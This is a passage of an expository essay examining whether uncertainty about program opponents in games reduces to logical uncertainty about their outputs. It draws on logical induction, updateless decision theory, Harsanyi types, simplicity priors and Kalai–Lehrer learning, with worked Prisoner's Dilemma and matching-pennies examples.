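# Whether uncertainty about other players reduces to logical uncertainty about their programs

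## Another player's move and a program's output

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what several players choose. A player usually doesn't know what the others will do, and game theorists call this *strategic uncertainty*. *Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, such as the output of a program one has read but not yet run. When the other players are computer programs, their moves are their outputs, so not knowing a move looks a lot like not knowing the result of a calculation one hasn't done. The *reduction thesis* is the claim that strategic uncertainty about players that are programs is nothing but logical uncertainty about those programs' outputs.

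Whether the claim is true depends a good deal on how strongly one means it. Stating it carefully takes some game theory and probability theory.

### Two games

In its simplest form, a game consists of a list of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. Payoffs are numbers, and higher is better. The players choose without seeing each other's choices.

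In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In each cell of the table, the first number is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A *best response* is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the others. Suppose the row player thinks the other will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating then has an expected payoff of 2q, and defecting has 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is higher by 1 whatever q is. So the row player can find a best response without predicting the other's move, provided that q stays the same whichever action the row player picks.

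A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, each a best response to the others. The Prisoner's Dilemma has one, in which both players defect and get 1 each, although they would each get 2 if both cooperated.

Matching pennies is the opposite kind of case. Two players each show heads or tails. If the coins match, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 0; if they differ, it's the other way round. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because whoever lost would have done better by switching. If the first player thinks the second will show heads with probability q, then showing heads has an expected payoff of q and showing tails has 1 − q. Heads is the best response when q is above one half, tails when it is below, and at exactly one half the player has no reason to prefer either. The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, meaning strategies that pick actions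 with set probabilities: both players show heads half the time, and each expects 1/2. (John Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium once players may mix.)

Everything in matching pennies hangs on predicting the other player.

### Players with beliefs, players in equilibrium

Game theorists treat strategic uncertainty in two ways. In epistemic game theory, which took shape in the 1980s, a player assigns probabilities to what the others will do and picks a best response to those beliefs. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker wrote in 1996 that other people's acts, like natural disasters, are "just facts about an uncertain world" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, 2015). On this view, strategic choice requires no special kind of rationality, and what the others want and think matters only as evidence about what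 they'll do.

The other way is to assume that the players are in equilibrium. This is a much stronger assumption than it looks, because rational players can fail to reach one. Suppose Ann and Bob each pick A or B. They get 2 each if both pick A, 1 each if both pick B, and nothing if they pick differently. Ann is certain that Bob will pick B, and Bob is certain that Ann will pick A. So Ann picks B and Bob picks A, and both get nothing because each made the best response to a false belief.

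Correct beliefs turn rational play into equilibrium play. Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger gave the best-known statement of this in 1995. For two players, it nearly restates the definition of Nash equilibrium: if both are rational and each knows what the other is choosing, their choices form an equilibrium. But the game has them choose without knowing each other's choices, so it is unclear how they would get this knowledge, a problem Tan and Werlang had already raised in 1988. One reply is that a shared history or culture can supply the knowledge, which seems reasonable for a rule like driving on the right but less so for two strangers playing matching pennies once.

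Aumann and Brandenburger's work also supports a reading of mixed strategies that suits programs well, in which nobody randomises. The probability of one half in matching pennies is one player's *credence*, or degree of belief, about the other's choice, which is itself definite. A program with no source of randomness shows either heads or tails, so the one half can only describe someone's ignorance of which it shows.

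### Not knowing what a known program outputs

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) starts from a computer with an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows what algorithm the computer runs can still be unsure of the output, for two reasons. They may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss they didn't see. This is *empirical* uncertainty, and they have to look at the coin to remove it. Or they may know the input but not have had time to do the calculation, such as working out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. This is *logical* uncertainty, which can be removed by thinking alone.

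In a report announced in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein describe the same condition as knowing a programming language and a program without knowing what the program outputs. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, imagine an agent that knows the exact mathematical description of its universe and still doesn't know most of what follows from it.

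Standard probability theory doesn't allow someone to give a probability of about 10% to a remote digit of pi being a 7, even though that seems natural for someone with no quick way of computing the digit. Let φ be the statement that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If φ is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies φ, since anything implies a true statement of arithmetic. Whenever A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A, so φ must be at least as probable as 1 + 1 = 2, which has probability 1. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation shows that φ must have probability 0.

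*Logical Uncertainty*, by Bloom and Demski, uses a bet to show that giving a mathematical claim a probability between 0 and 1 can lead to an absurd conclusion. Suppose someone gives probability 0.5 to the claim that the googolth digit of pi (the one in position 10 to the power 100) is odd. Either the claim that the digit is odd or the claim that it is even must be false, and a false mathematical statement implies anything, including that this person will win a billion dollars. A half chance of a billion dollars is worth $500 million, so the bet must be worth at least that much.

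The trouble comes from assuming *logical omniscience*, the idealisation that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Formal theories of knowledge make the same assumption, and Joseph Halpern and Riccardo Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, trace it to the use of possible worlds. In such theories, a person knows whatever holds in every world they consider possible. Logical truths hold in all of these worlds, so the person knows every logical truth, including ones nobody has thought of. Halpern and Pucella examine four repairs, one of which is to allow "impossible" worlds, where a calculation has a different result from its real one.

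I. J. Good had seen the difficulty by 1950, and in 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage complained that a person betting on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computing cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied that the problem applied to logical consequence in general. Hacking and others have tried requiring B to be at least as probable as A only once somebody has proved that A implies B. That leaves open what the probabilities should be before there is a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial answer with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time.

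### The thesis in three strengths

The reduction thesis can mean at least three things, each going further than the one before.

(a) For an opponent whose program one knows, all uncertainty about the opponent's move is logical.

In general, uncertainty about an opponent's move combines uncertainty about which program the opponent is running with logical uncertainty about what that program outputs.

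(c) A player who has handled both of those parts needs no separate theory of equilibrium.

The first claim is nearly true by definition, but the word "program" needs care. An opponent that reads the clock or tosses a coin before moving leaves a player with empirical uncertainty even if the player knows its code. Knowing the program must therefore include knowing its inputs, and any random bits it uses count as inputs. On this definition, the opponent is in the same position as the computer calculating the digit of pi.

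The second claim has a formula:

P(move) = Σₚ P(p) × P(p outputs the move)

The sum runs over every program p that the opponent might be running. P(p) is the player's credence that the opponent is running p, and the second factor is the player's logical credence that p, when run, produces the move in question. Suppose a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma thinks there are two candidates, with credence 0.6 in the first and 0.4 in the second. The player has read both programs and run neither, and has logical credence 0.9 that the first cooperates and 0.25 that the second does. Then the probability that the opponent cooperates is

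0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.54 + 0.10 = 0.64.

Suppose the first program cooperates and the second defects. A logically omniscient player who still assigned probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the two programs would replace 0.9 with 1 and 0.25 with 0, giving a 0.6 probability of cooperation. A player who learned that the opponent was running the first program, but hadn't run it, would put that probability at 0.9. To be certain, a player would need to know both which program the opponent was running and what it outputs.

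The two kinds of uncertainty can affect a decision by different amounts. Suppose the same numbers apply to matching pennies, so that 0.9 and 0.25 are the credences that the first and second programs show heads, and the player wins if the coins match. With no further information, the best response is heads, which wins with probability 0.64. If the player knew which program the opponent was running, the best response would be heads against the first (winning with probability 0.9) and tails against the second (0.75), for an average of 0.84. If the player could instead run both programs, but didn't know which one the opponent had, the average would be only 0.72, assuming the two outputs are independent. In this example, learning which program the opponent has raises the probability of winning by 0.20, and learning the outputs raises it by 0.08. Some other credences would reverse the order. Savage's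 complaint about the burden of calculation applies to the second gain. If the burden of running the programs outweighs the 0.08, the player does better to stay uncertain.

The formula is mostly the ordinary rule for averaging over cases, but its second factor can only be 0 or 1 for a logically omniscient player, so using a value like 0.9 already presupposes some theory of logical uncertainty. The formula also assumes that meeting a program gives the player no evidence about its output, which could easily be false. If a tournament admits only programs that have done well in earlier rounds, then meeting p as an opponent is some evidence about how p plays, and the logical credence should take account of it. Using the credence that p outputs the move *given that the opponent is running p* fixes this. The calculation still has two parts, but they are less separate than the formula suggests. The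 formula also doesn't specify where the player's *prior over programs*, the 0.6 and 0.4, should come from.

The third claim concerns which theory players need rather than what their uncertainty is made of. It applies Stalnaker's attitude to programs. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, object that classical game theory gives players a special status, when in the real world they are no more fundamentally special than "rocks or clouds". They look for a foundation on which the other players are an ordinary part of the environment. Demski and Garrabrant have a similar complaint about Nash equilibrium. It keeps the players' beliefs about each other consistent, but it does so by giving them a correct picture of the world, when one would like them to arrive at it by learning.

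These are good reasons to want the third claim to be true, but they don't show that it is, and Fallenstein and colleagues say that finding such a foundation isn't trivial. The claim is easy to believe in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the player calculates a probability of 0.64, sees that cooperating is worth 1.28 and defecting 2.28, and defects without considering equilibrium. It is harder to believe in matching pennies, where the opponent's program may well be using the same formula to calculate its own probability for the player's move. The player's logical credence about that program is then partly a credence about the probability it will calculate for the player's move.

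## The view that the two uncertainties are one

The reduction thesis is hard to defend when two programs calculate each other's moves. Its supporters begin with an easier case, in which the opponent's program simply runs and outputs a move. Their argument for this case has four premises.

1. The opponent is a computation.
2. Its program and its input together fix its move.
3. A player who knows both the program and the input therefore lacks only the result.
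4. Someone who hasn't worked out a remote digit of pi also lacks only a result.

If all four are true, not knowing the move and not knowing the digit are both cases of logical uncertainty.

### Where the premises come from

The first premise is clearest in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a LessWrong forum post that proposed what people later called *updateless decision theory*. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, and treats the physical universe as a program that runs this algorithm as a subroutine. Any other players in the universe must then be parts of the same program.

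In one of Dai's examples, the other party is a subroutine. A being called Omega tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the AI $10,000, provided Omega predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. Dai writes this as a short program in which the coin is an input and Omega's prediction is the output of a function, and the AI has to examine the function's code to judge its accuracy. Let a be the probability that the function predicts payment if the AI is the kind that pays, and b the probability if it isn't. Paying costs $100 after heads and raises the expected gain after tails by $10,000 × (a − b). Heads and tails are equally likely, so paying is worthwhile if a − b is above 0.01. The coin's probability reflects empirical uncertainty, while a and b reflect logical uncertainty because they depend on how well the AI understands code it can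 read.

Demski and Garrabrant use a video game to support the second premise. A player can be unsure which game they are playing, and this uncertainty is empirical. But once a deterministic game is fixed, which button presses lead to which pictures on the screen is a logical fact. The same is true if the game is replaced with an opponent's program.

The third comes from Dai, who writes that an agent can't be certain what will follow from its choice because it isn't logically omniscient. The proposal gives the agent a "mathematical intuition" that produces probabilities for the outputs of programs, but doesn't specify how it would work. A comment under the post explains why the agent needs one. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly decide any interesting property of the behaviour of every program, so an AI that has to predict other programs must use methods that sometimes give wrong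 answers, and therefore needs some way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

This gap mattered most in games. In the same discussion, Dai wondered whether anyone could make sense of such problems without a formal theory of how programs' outputs are correlated. A supporter of updateless decision theory later said, similarly, that how its agents behave in multiplayer games was an open problem, and that the main thing missing was a theory of logical uncertainty.

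The fourth premise comes from an example that Garrabrant and colleagues use to define logical uncertainty, a computer that calculates a digit of pi. Levine (2026) applies the idea to games in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians. An agent that meets an unfamiliar program may need some degree of confidence about what the program will do before the agent has a proof either way, and Levine calls this a case of logical uncertainty.

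### Opponents as robots

The argument treats the opponent as a mechanism. In *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?*, AlephNeil (2010) writes that if the theory includes other players at all, it has to treat them as "robots". The player tries to work out what they will do from their source code alone, rather than by asking what would be rational for someone with their goals. But AlephNeil presents this as a limit of the theory, which is meant for the decisions of a single player and is of little help with games that have several. Someone can accept treating other players as robots as a simplification without believing that it loses nothing.

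Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher developing a related theory, went further in the discussion under Dai's post. Dai had described two AIs from different planets that meet in space and play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, unable to know or guess each other's source code. Dai expected them to defect. Yudkowsky answered that arguing they will defect already involves guessing what their source code outputs. He added that if the first three such meetings had ended in mutual cooperation, Dai would expect the same of the fourth, even though nothing physical connects the planets. The connection would be logical, as when people in two distant galaxies factorise 123,456 and get the same answer.

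Yudkowsky is right that forecasting a program's move means forecasting its output. But neither AI in this story knows the other's program, so the third premise doesn't apply to them. Each AI's forecast also depends on a guess about what sort of program the other is running, and the four premises don't show how to replace that guess with a calculation.

Game theorists had argued about a similar idea in the 1980s, though it didn't involve programs. In *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, Kadane and Larkey (1982) explored what happens to game theory if a player holds subjective probabilities about the opponents' moves. They thought that the field's long search for "solution concepts", rules such as Nash equilibrium that pick out how rational players will play, had blurred the difference between advising players and describing them. They also thought some of the field's main distinctions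 were unimportant, such as whether a game has two players or many, and whether one player's gain is always another's loss. A player who has a probability for each combination of the others' moves calculates expected payoffs in the same way in all these games. Kadane and Larkey found that it matters more whether the players meet once or repeatedly. Repeated meetings give a player evidence for revising those probabilities.

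The game theorist John Harsanyi objected that this throws away information. In *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* (1982), he argued that solution concepts try to describe rational action among players who all expect each other to be rational. A player who ignores these concepts therefore ignores the fact that the others are rational and expect rationality in return. Harsanyi thought the concepts useful for forming reasonable expectations even when players aren't fully rational.

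Supporters of the thesis have a fairly good reply when the opponent is a known program. If the program is rational, its rationality follows from its code, so a player who knows the code already has that information in principle. Being told it can still save work in practice. For example, a player might learn that a program never picks an action when another would give it a higher payoff whatever the opponent did. The player can then conclude, without running the program, that it defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Harsanyi's information is then one more fact that helps to predict an output. It helps much less in matching pennies, where knowing that the opponent is rational doesn't favour heads or tails.

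### Prices for sentences

Dai used "mathematical intuition" as a placeholder. Seven years later, logical induction made it precise, at least for a reasoner with plenty of time.

Suppose a player wants a probability for the sentence "the opponent cooperates", where the opponent is a particular program with a particular input. A formal language for arithmetic can refer to programs, so this is a mathematical sentence, and the player can write it down without running the program. Each day, a logical inductor sets a price for a share in every sentence in the language, including this one. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 64 cents on day n represents a probability of 0.64 that day.

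Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems and adds them to a list. In the standard example of Garrabrant and colleagues, the list on day n contains everything that Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for whole numbers, can prove in at most n characters. If the opponent's program takes a billion steps to run, a proof that it cooperates may be very long, and the result may not appear on the list for a long time. The player wants a sensible price before then.

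Sensible prices come from traders, which are programs. Each day a trader reads the prices so far and computes how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. Its running time on day n can grow only polynomially in n (like n² or n³, but not like 2ⁿ). If a market kept the price of 1 + 1 = 2 at 50 cents forever, a trader could buy one share a day. If the proof arrived on day 10, the trader would have spent $5 by then. Each share it bought after that would cost 50 cents and be worth $1, so its profit would grow by 50 cents a day without end.

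A trader like this *exploits* the market, meaning that it has unlimited possible gains but limited possible losses. A trader's possible gains and losses by a given day are its results under every way of assigning "true" and "false" to the sentences that the theorems proved so far leave open. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper on the same method, defines a logical inductor as a computable reasoning process that no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit.

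Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Each day, their algorithm combines the orders of a growing collection of traders, with a limit on what each can lose, and then looks for prices at which the combined orders can make almost no profit. It can always find them, because traders have to change their orders gradually as the prices change. Without that rule, the sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" would cause trouble. At any price under 50 cents the sentence is true and a trader would buy it, while at 50 cents or more it is false and the trader would sell, so no price would satisfy both sides. (Two programs that each predict the other can get into a similar tangle.)

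Because traders cannot exploit the market, its prices reflect patterns long before the proofs arrive. Suppose an opponent cooperates in every round of an endless series, although each move takes far longer to compute than the one before and there is no general proof that the program always cooperates. If the price of "the opponent cooperates in round n" kept falling below 95 cents on day n, a trader could buy a share, wait until the process had run the program and proved the sentence, collect at least 5 cents of profit, and repeat this forever. So the price must approach $1, and from some round onwards the player will be nearly sure of each move by day n, however long the proof takes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new claims after checking enough of his earlier unproved ones.

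The prices also come to reflect logical relationships between sentences. If an opponent must show either heads or tails, the prices of "the opponent shows heads" and "the opponent shows tails" will approach a total of $1, even if the player doesn't know which is true.

Levine applies this to the sentence "the opponent cooperates." Some game-playing programs search up to a fixed limit for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, and they either find one or don't. A logical inductor instead gives the player a degree of confidence that changes as more proofs are found. This is mathematically precise, as Levine says, but the survey includes no worked example of a game. The Prisoner's Dilemma wouldn't be much of a test, because defecting is better however likely the opponent is to cooperate, unless the player's choice has some bearing on the opponent's.

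### An opponent who plays digits of pi

Matching pennies is a better test, because the player's best response depends entirely on the probability it assigns to the opponent showing heads. Suppose the opponent chooses its move in round n from the digit of pi in position A(n, n), where A is the Ackermann function. It shows heads if the digit is even and tails if it is odd. The Ackermann function grows so fast that by round 4 the position is a number too long for anyone to write out. The player has read this program, knows which round it is, and wins by matching the opponent's move.

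Nothing here is random, and the player knows everything except the result. A theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues covers such cases if the digits are *pseudorandom* relative to the market, meaning that no efficient rule, even one that uses the market's own prices, can pick out an endless series of rounds in which even digits turn up more or less than half the time. The price on day n of "the opponent shows heads in round n" then approaches 50 cents as n grows. As before, a trader could profit if it didn't. Buying whenever the price was 45 cents or less would pay $1 about half the time, for an average gain of at least 5 cents a share. Selling at 55 cents or more would work equally well.

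With the price near 50 cents, heads and tails each give the player an expected payoff of about 1/2, the same as in the game's equilibrium. Yet nobody has tossed a coin or reasoned about equilibrium, and the opponent's program contains nothing about the player. The example supports the thesis well because a probability that game theorists usually get from a mixed strategy comes here from the difficulty of a calculation.

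That difficulty depends on the player as well as on the opponent. If the opponent used the nth digit of pi in round n, a program could compute the digit in time polynomial in n. Traders could then buy shares in heads before even digits and sell them before odd ones, pushing the price towards $1 and $0 respectively. The player would eventually win almost every round. A player with a vastly bigger computer could also beat the opponent that uses the Ackermann function this way.

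Garrabrant and colleagues also consider a sequence in which all the sentences in a block use the same remote digit, and the blocks have lengths 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. An opponent that played like this might show heads a billion times in a row. As long as nobody can calculate the digit, one half is the right probability for each round in the block, but the player's record would look terrible, because the player would have forecast 50% a billion times and seen heads every time.

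A player who could watch the rounds would do far better, because the first move of the block would show whether the digit was even, and the player could then match all the others. So a player can remove logical uncertainty by looking as well as by thinking, if something in the world has already done the calculation. This makes the two kinds of uncertainty less distinct than their definitions suggest.

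### An opponent who tosses a coin

An opponent who tosses a real coin and shows whatever comes up leaves the player with empirical uncertainty. This is consistent with the four premises, because the toss counts as one of the program's inputs and the player doesn't meet the condition in the third premise.

Dai treats chance in the same way in another example, where an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn with five red and five white ones. The program for the urn has no randomness. Its input is a number from 1 to 3,628,800, one for each order in which the ten balls can come out. The AI knows the program but doesn't see this number, so its uncertainty about the colours is uncertainty about the input. It still does best by giving the usual probability of red at each draw, which is the share of red balls among those that remain. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red, and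 the AI's probability for red goes from 1/2 to 4/9 and then 3/8.

The same market can handle both kinds of opponent. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a sequence of real coin tosses is almost certain to be pseudorandom in their sense. They also suggest that an inductor could set prices for the bits of a webcam image alongside mathematical sentences, and so learn about the world and about logic at once. Before the move, a player facing the coin and a player facing remote digits of pi would both assign heads a probability of one half and be indifferent between heads and tails. But extra computing time would help only the player facing the digits, while a glimpse of the coin would greatly help the player facing the coin.

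Calling the coin an input preserves the argument but narrows its conclusion. If the opponent only copies a coin, the logical part of the problem is trivial and all the uncertainty that matters is empirical. The thesis is most informative about opponents that are deterministic and hard to compute, and least informative about the randomising opponents that game theorists often have in mind.

### Beliefs on an early day

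A more serious problem with using logical induction in a game is that its guarantees concern the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor after any change to its prices on a finite number of days. Their example sets every price to zero on day 23. If the game falls on that day, the player gives probability zero to both "the opponent shows heads" and "the opponent shows tails". A sensible algorithm needn't have days like that, but the logical induction criterion doesn't rule them out.

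A player also can't find out in general how long to wait. The price of any provable sentence eventually rises above 99 cents, or any other threshold below a dollar, and stays there, but no computable rule can give a deadline for every such sentence and threshold. With these deadlines, one could find out whether any given sentence was provable by checking its price, and no program can do that for all sentences. A player who cares about a single sentence, such as the one about tonight's opponent, also has no obvious way to direct the inductor's computation toward it.

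Supporters of the thesis can reply that all this is beside the point. They claim that ignorance of a known program's move is the same kind of ignorance as not knowing a digit of pi, and a person can have foolish early beliefs about a digit of pi too. This seems right as a defence of the four premises. But a player in a one-off game against an unfamiliar program needs a probability for a single sentence at a particular time, and logical induction gives no guarantee about that probability. It offers more to a player who will meet a long series of related programs, but it still supplies only probabilities, and results about learners that choose their own moves have to come from elsewhere.

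## The view that not knowing the program is a separate uncertainty

A player who has read the opponent's program and knows its inputs is uncertain only about its output, but most players never see the program. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists*, an online guide to a family of theories that includes Dai's, treats choices as the outputs of algorithms, yet it describes knowledge of other people's algorithms as often "probabilistic at best". People have only probabilistic guesses about each other's algorithms, which is one reason they find it harder to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma than two programs that know each other's code.

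Even a logically omniscient player can't deduce which program the opponent is running, because every candidate is consistent with all of mathematics. To find out, the player needs empirical evidence, such as who wrote the program or what it did in earlier rounds. Claim (b) is therefore only a partial reduction, because it still needs a prior over programs.

Dai's picture of the universe as one large program replaces empirical uncertainty about the opponent with empirical uncertainty about the universe. If the universe is a program, then which opponent a player meets is part of its output, and a player who knew the program could in principle work it out. But nobody knows which program the universe is, and that is an empirical question too.

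### Types and programs

Game theorists could represent unknown opponents long before anyone wrote about players reading source code. In a three-part paper of 1967–68, Harsanyi considered players who may not know each other's payoffs, options or information. Ann's choice then depends on what she expects Bob to do, which depends on what she thinks Bob expects of her, and so on without end. Harsanyi solved this by giving each player a *type*, which stands for all the private information that could affect the player's beliefs about the payoffs and about the other players' types. In the version that epistemic game theorists use, each type comes with probabilities for the other players' types and actions. A small table of these probabilities can represent the endless series of beliefs about beliefs, because one can find what Ann thinks Bob thinks by looking up Bob's possible types, then repeat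 the step for each further level.

An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has Ann and Bob trying to coordinate. They get 3 each if both pick A, 1 each if both pick B, and nothing if they pick differently. Bob has two possible types. Call him *confident* if he is certain that Ann will pick A, and *doubtful* if he gives this a probability of only 0.2. Ann has one type, with these beliefs about Bob:

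| | Bob picks A | Bob picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob is confident** | 0.5 | 0 |
| **Bob is doubtful** | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Ann's probability that Bob picks A is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Picking A is worth 2.7 to her and picking B only 0.1, so she picks A.

A doubtful Bob would do better to pick B, which has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, than A, which has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6. Yet Ann thinks a doubtful Bob would pick A four times out of five. She allows that Bob might not pick the action with the higher expected payoff given his beliefs, and her probability that he will is only 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

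Bob's type specifies what he believes but not what he does. A program and its inputs determine a move, even if the program contains nothing one could call a belief. To get from beliefs to actions, Harsanyi and most later writers on games of this kind assumed that every type picks the action with the highest expected payoff. This assumption reduces all of a player's strategic uncertainty to uncertainty about the payoffs and what the players believe about them, and the reduction has nothing to do with unfinished calculations.

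Types leave no obvious place for unfinished calculations. The usual models assume logical omniscience, so two players of the same type can't differ because one has got further with a calculation. One could add a separate type for each stage of the calculation, but specifying what a player should believe at each stage is itself the problem of logical uncertainty.

If Ann plays Bob once, only the 0.9 matters to her choice. The encyclopedia quotes Kadane and Larkey's remark that in a game played once, a player can average out every opinion except the one about the opponent's behaviour. If Ann and Bob play repeatedly, the possibilities she averaged over to get the 0.9 also matter, because each of Bob's moves will count in favour of some and against others.

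### A prior that favours short programs

A player who knows nothing about where the opponent came from still needs a prior over programs. A popular proposal, dating back to Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s, is to favour short programs. A program of n bits gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. If no complete program in the language is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1. Every program gets some weight, so the player doesn't have to list the candidate programs.

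Such a prior is only partly a matter of empirical uncertainty. Some programs run forever without producing a move, and no general method can identify them all. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the simplicity priors in common use add up to less than 1, and that a computer can only approximate them from below. Its estimates rise toward the right values, but it can't determine how far off they still are.

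The length of a program also depends on the programming language. This hardly matters in the long run for someone predicting the weather, because any program in one language can be turned into a program in another by adding an interpreter. If the interpreters between two languages each take 100 bits, the priors based on those languages never differ in a program's weight by more than a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. That factor is enormous but fixed, so enough data will outweigh it.

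In a game, the players may have to act before they have any data, and each may have to guess the other's prior. For example, two players of matching pennies might consider only the programs "always heads" and "always tails", which take 3 and 5 bits in language L, and 5 and 3 bits in language M. The weights in L are 1/8 and 1/32, so a player using L gives a probability of 0.8 to the other player showing heads, and a player using M gives it 0.2. The first player, who wants to match, will therefore open with heads if using L and tails if using M. If the second player assumes that the first is using L, it will show tails, and it will lose if the first is using M.

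The second player could hedge by giving a probability to each language. But a simplicity prior over languages has to measure their complexity in some language, and the first player would then have to guess which, which is Harsanyi's regress again. The definition of a simplicity prior doesn't explain why both players would use the same language. For that, they would need a shared history or convention, which some game theorists also use to explain how players come to know which equilibrium they are in.

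### An opponent missing from the list

Once play begins, a player can use Bayes' rule to revise the prior. Suppose a player in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma considers three programs possible:

| Opponent's program | Before play | After one cooperation | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 1/2 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1 |
| **Cooperate twice, then defect** | 1/3 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 0 |
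| **Always defect** | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first cooperation rules out the program that always defects. The probabilities of the other two added up to 5/6, so dividing each by 5/6 gives new probabilities of 3/5 and 2/5. The second cooperation doesn't change these probabilities, because both remaining programs were certain to cooperate in that round. The third leaves only the program that always cooperates.

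These programs are so simple that the player can immediately tell what each will do. The player therefore has no logical uncertainty, which is the reverse of the case where the opponent plays remote digits of pi.

Now suppose the opponent is running a program that isn't on the list, one that cooperates four times and then defects. After three rounds the player is certain that the opponent will always cooperate. The opponent cooperates in the fourth round, as the player expected, but defects in the fifth. To update by Bayes' rule, the player has to divide by the probability it gave to that defection, which is zero. The posterior is therefore undefined, and a faster computer wouldn't help.

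In this example the mistake does not lower the player's payoff. None of the programs reacts to the player's moves, so defecting in every round is the best response to all of them. In matching pennies, with heads in place of cooperation, a first player with these beliefs would lose the fifth round and have no basis for choosing a move in the sixth.

The player could have avoided this by giving the missing program a very small prior probability. Suppose that prior was 1/1,000, with the priors of the other three programs scaled down so that the total stayed at 1. After four cooperations, the missing program's probability would be about 1/500, and the defection in the fifth round would raise it to 1.

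Another solution is to abandon a belief that has failed. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), Dean Foster and Peyton Young study players who hold hypotheses about their opponents' strategies and often test them against recent moves. When a hypothesis fails, the player adopts a new one. This is sensible, but it isn't part of Bayes' rule, so these players are no longer updating a single prior over programs.

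### A grain of truth

In game theory, a player's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the other players actually use. A strategy here is a rule that gives a move, or probabilities for moves, after every possible history of the game. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who repeat the same game forever, see all past moves and know their own payoffs. Each player starts with a prior over the others' strategies, updates it by Bayes' rule and plays a best response to it. They showed that if every prior contains a grain of truth, the players learn to predict each other, and in the long run they play nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

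The reason they learn to predict is easiest to see when the opponent doesn't randomise. Suppose the player gives the opponent's actual program a prior probability of 1/1,000. Then the probability the player gives, before play, to the whole sequence of the opponent's actual moves is at least 1/1,000. This probability is also the product of the player's forecasts for each of those moves. If the player gave the actual move a probability of 0.9 or less in 66 rounds, the product would be at most 0.9⁶⁶, which is below 1/1,000. So the player can give the actual move a probability of 0.9 or less in at most 65 rounds, however long the game lasts.

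Once the players predict each other well, each best-responds to something close to what the others actually do, which is roughly the definition of equilibrium. A player may still be wrong about how an opponent would react to moves that nobody makes.

The theorem is the best support so far for claim (c), that players who handle their uncertainty well need no separate theory of equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger left open how players could come to have correct beliefs about each other. Kalai and Lehrer's players learn them by watching each other, without being told which equilibrium to play.

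But each player's prior must give some probability to what the others do, and what the others do is a best response to *their* priors. A set of strategies that meets this requirement must therefore contain the best responses to beliefs about that same set. Kalai and Lehrer gave an example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which Wyeth and colleagues restate, using a set of *grim triggers*. Each strategy cooperates until a certain round or until anyone defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One member of the set has no such round, so it never defects first.

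Suppose a player is certain that the opponent is using some grim trigger but doesn't know which. Once either player has defected, the opponent will defect forever, and the best response is to do the same. Until then, the player only has to decide when to defect first, if ever. A player who is fairly sure that the opponent will first defect in round 10 may want to defect in round 9. Whatever the player decides, the resulting strategy is a grim trigger. So if both players start with priors that give every grim trigger some probability, both priors contain a grain of truth.

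The three-program prior has the same property if both players hold it. Each player will defect in every round, because that is the best response to all three programs, and each assigns probability 1/6 to an opponent who always defects. The prior failed earlier because the opponent played in a way that nobody with that prior would.

Both sets are tiny, though. A player who believes the opponent uses a grim trigger strategy assigns no probability to an opponent who defects once and then goes back to cooperating. A much larger set, such as all programs, would be better.

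### Priors that exclude their own best responses

In many games, larger sets fail. John Nachbar gives an example in which each player thinks the other is tossing a biased coin in every round, and is unsure only of the bias. Each player's prior covers every bias from 0 to 1. If the opponent really were tossing such a coin, the player would learn its bias.

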